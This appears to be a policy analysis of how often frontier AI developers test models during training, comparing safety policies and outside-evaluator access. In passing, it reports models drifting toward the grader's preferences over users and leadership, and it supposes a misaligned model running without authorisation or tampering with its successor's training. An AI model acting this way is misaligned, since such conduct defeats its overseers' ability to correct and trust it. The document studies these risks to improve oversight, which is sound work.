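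In the same policy, Anthropic acknowledged that testing a model partway through training is difficult, because the model has not yet been fine-tuned and its performance may not rise in proportion to computation. The company therefore committed to fine-tuning unfinished models before evaluating them. If a model reached the warning level before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. If the model had already passed the level of real concern, staff would immediately lock down access to its parameters, and senior managers would consider deleting them.

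The October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger and lengthened the interval from three months to six. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute on relevant automated tests or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If neither applied, no further testing was necessary.

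Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive assessment, and the decision based on it, within about a month of the trigger. In a five-week training run, a month-long assessment that began after the first week would end at about the same time as the training. While waiting for the results, the developer would have to pause training or rely on a safety margin and the quick tests. Anthropic also planned to forecast how much results would improve before the next round, which is reasonable for a steady trend but offers little protection against a sudden change.

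Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, replaced these triggers with a reporting schedule. Version 3.4, from July, keeps that schedule with some adjustments. Under section 3.1, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models that were publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any internally used model that Anthropic has judged to pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company automatically meets this standard.

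Between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, but the rule doesn't limit how long the model can be in use before Anthropic makes that determination. Section 3.1 also has no effective-compute trigger and doesn't require a report for an undeployed checkpoint. Anthropic may well test such checkpoints, but this part of the policy no longer specifies how often.

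Periodic assessment can be slow to settle a question. On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, just over 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

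Other developers' commitments vary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve published policies covered the frequency of evaluations. The table summarises the passages METR quotes from the eight policies other than Anthropic's, as they stood in December 2025.

| Developer | When evaluations take place | Stated maximum interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For new or updated deployments that could reach a new risk threshold, including major internal agents; on a checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it | None |
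| Google DeepMind | Risk assessment for a new frontier model's first external deployment and for later versions with material gains; automated tests may follow a training run | None |
| Microsoft | During pre-training, after it and before deployment | Six months |
| Amazon | On an ongoing basis, including during training and before deployment | None |
| Meta | On a first checkpoint, with further tests if it does well enough | None |
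| Naver | Quarterly, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold | Three months |
| G42 | Throughout the model's life, with in-depth tests if simple ones can't rule out a danger | None |
| Magic | Dangerous-capability tests once a finished run exceeds 50% on a coding benchmark | None |

Only three of the nine policies, including Anthropic's at the time, gave a maximum interval in these passages. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly tied their assessments to deployments and to significant gains in capability. This lets a company concentrate on the models that seem most dangerous, but it depends on the company noticing a significant change, which is difficult if the change occurs between tests. OpenAI's provision for testing a checkpoint during development is useful for a risk the company can foresee, but it does not require regular tests of a run that seems safe.

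The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, comes closest to a two-level schedule. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. Each company decides how far apart these points are and can define them by time, training computation, stage of development or access, among other things. The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the Code's standards for full ones, which include state-of-the-art elicitation. Companies must complete a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market and whenever they have reason to think that their earlier justification no longer holds. For its most capable models on the market, a company must also update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months.

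California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. They could include findings about unreleased models, but this requirement does not set a schedule for testing checkpoints.

### Why an interval in computation is not enough

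The fourfold rule works well if abilities only increase. Suppose f(C) is a model's ability at effective compute C, and a developer tests the model at C and at 4C. If f never falls, then

f(x) ≤ f(4C) for every x between C and 4C

so a safe result at 4C also covers every checkpoint since the last test. Anthropic added a margin to allow for a rise between tests. It aimed to have its evaluations trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. In the worst case, a model at C is only just below the trigger, the next test is at 4C and the danger begins at about 6C. Training could then continue until effective compute had grown by another factor of 1.5 while the evaluation took place.

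None of this holds if f can fall. A dangerous ability could appear at 2C and disappear by 3C, and the model would pass both tests. The margin wouldn't help, because it only protects against a model moving too far up a rising curve.

The intervals can also be very long in tokens. Suppose a 6-trillion-token run will end at 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model, and effective compute grows in proportion to tokens. The fourfold rule then requires tests at 1.5 trillion tokens and at the end, 4.5 trillion tokens apart. Together, the two tests would have about a 1% chance of catching an episode that lasts 0.04 trillion tokens and occurs at a random time. If the run ends at three times the effective compute of the last tested model, the rule requires no test. A five-week run could also begin and end between two quarterly evaluations.

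Tracking effective compute more often would not solve the problem, because the measure is too smooth. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned loss on a test set, and in its 2025 policy Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets related to the dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science. A brief change in one narrow ability would barely move either measure. In OLMo 3's arithmetic collapse, the checkpoints just before and after it were less than 2% apart in training tokens, so a fourfold rule would have treated all three as practically the same model.

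The best argument for spacing full tests widely is that elicitation may reveal an ability that ordinary prompts miss. OLMo 3 recovered its arithmetic within 20 billion tokens, so it had probably kept much of what it needed, and a short fine-tuning run might have restored the ability at the checkpoint that scored zero. If abilities are steadier under elicitation than under prompting, developers can learn more about nearby checkpoints from a full test than the quick scores suggest. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning the collapsed checkpoint and those on either side of it, then comparing the results.

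Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning would not remove all the differences. Wen and colleagues compared two OLMo 3 checkpoints, and one resisted far more attacks than the other even after the same post-training. A dangerous ability could also show up as an occasional success. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by counting an autonomy task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass such a task 40% of the time. Repeated attempts make a full test more sensitive, but they can't show how a different checkpoint would have performed.

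A limit on the amount of computation between tests is still useful because it guarantees some testing during a large increase in scale and is easy for a developer to plan for. Testing at calendar intervals covers improvements in tools and post-training, and alarms from the quick tests catch at least some of the sudden changes between scheduled tests.

### Do unreleased checkpoints matter?

A critic of this schedule could reply that testers should spend their limited time on one excellent evaluation before release, rather than on 300 intermediate checkpoints. The public never uses those checkpoints, and most exist for only a few hours before training moves on, but a mistake about the released model could affect millions of people.

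This is a good argument for testing the released model most thoroughly, but a less convincing one for ignoring the other checkpoints, because a checkpoint can cause harm without being publicly released. The company may use it internally, someone may steal it, or developers may train it further.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise during this internal use. A misaligned model might start running without authorisation inside a company or tamper with the training of its successor, and a test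 just before public release would come too late to prevent either.

Theft matters because merely possessing a capable model can be dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy called this a containment risk and separated it from the risks of deployment. A thief could also fine-tune a stolen checkpoint to remove its safety training or strengthen a faint ability. The developer's own further training could also strengthen such an ability, so a checkpoint that looks harmless may be a bad starting point for the next model.

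How much these risks matter depends on what happens to the checkpoint. If nobody uses it and the developer soon deletes it, an odd score may be only scientifically interesting. A full test is therefore most valuable before a checkpoint is put to a new use, such as helping with research, generating training data or becoming the starting point for another model. Quick tests of the other checkpoints help the developer notice when one needs special protection or when training is producing something unexpected.

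### Problems that began before release

Apollo Research cites the Hugging Face incident as a recent example of a problem that began long before the final checkpoint, and argues that testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. The incident is good evidence against testing only at the end, but weaker evidence for any particular schedule, because frequent tests would have helped only if they had covered the relevant behaviour and staff had acted on the results.

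Reinforcement learning has produced a more gradual change. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour the preferences of the grader, the system that scores their answers, as this training progresses. They can come to put those preferences above users' instructions and even above the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

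A test after training could have measured how strongly the finished model favoured the grader, but not whether the tendency had grown during reinforcement learning. That growth suggests that the training encouraged it. A developer who knows when such a tendency grew can go back to a checkpoint from before the growth, change the reward and train again. If the new run doesn't develop the tendency, the original reward was probably a cause. Without the earlier checkpoint, the developer would have to repeat more of the training or try to correct the behaviour afterwards.

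Apollo Research and OpenAI have followed this work with a pilot that examines whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They also look for subversion in evaluations and internal use, and examine whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Checking at several stages suits changing behaviour better than a single pre-release test, because each stage could reveal a problem that the others miss.

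### Can outside evaluators see models in training?

The clearest case of access during training is the Apollo Research pilot at OpenAI. Six Apollo staff are to work inside the company for four months and assess models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment", under rules that limit what they can see. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot. As a result, the evaluators may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

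The pilot is one of four that OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*; the others are with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They do not all have the same purpose. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of the company's internal post-training alignment evaluations. Such a review can show whether the evaluations measure deception or manipulation well, which is valuable, but it is different from testing a series of checkpoints. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the scheme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

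Anthropic gives METR what it calls "employee-like access." In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, including some information about computation and training, so it gives evaluators deep access instead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. This access could extend to unfinished models. But METR's November 5 publications cover the pace of AI research at Anthropic and the company's August Risk Report, so they are weak evidence that METR can test checkpoints during a training run.

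Outsiders also depend on what evaluators can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. The evidence for a finding about a training run would probably include details of the data, computation or methods, the kind of information companies most want to protect.

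If evaluators can't follow a run as it happens, access to the stored checkpoints afterwards would still be useful, provided that the evaluators choose which ones to test. A developer could pick the checkpoints with the best scores, even unintentionally. Suppose 5% of the checkpoints have a problem that a full test would detect. Twenty checkpoints chosen at random would include at least one of these 64% of the time, and 45 would do so 90% of the time. If each full test takes 1% of the training computation, 45 tests would take 45% of it, so the evaluators would do better to run the quick tests on the whole archive and most of their full tests on checkpoints with unusual results. They should still pick a few at random, in case the quick tests miss a problem.
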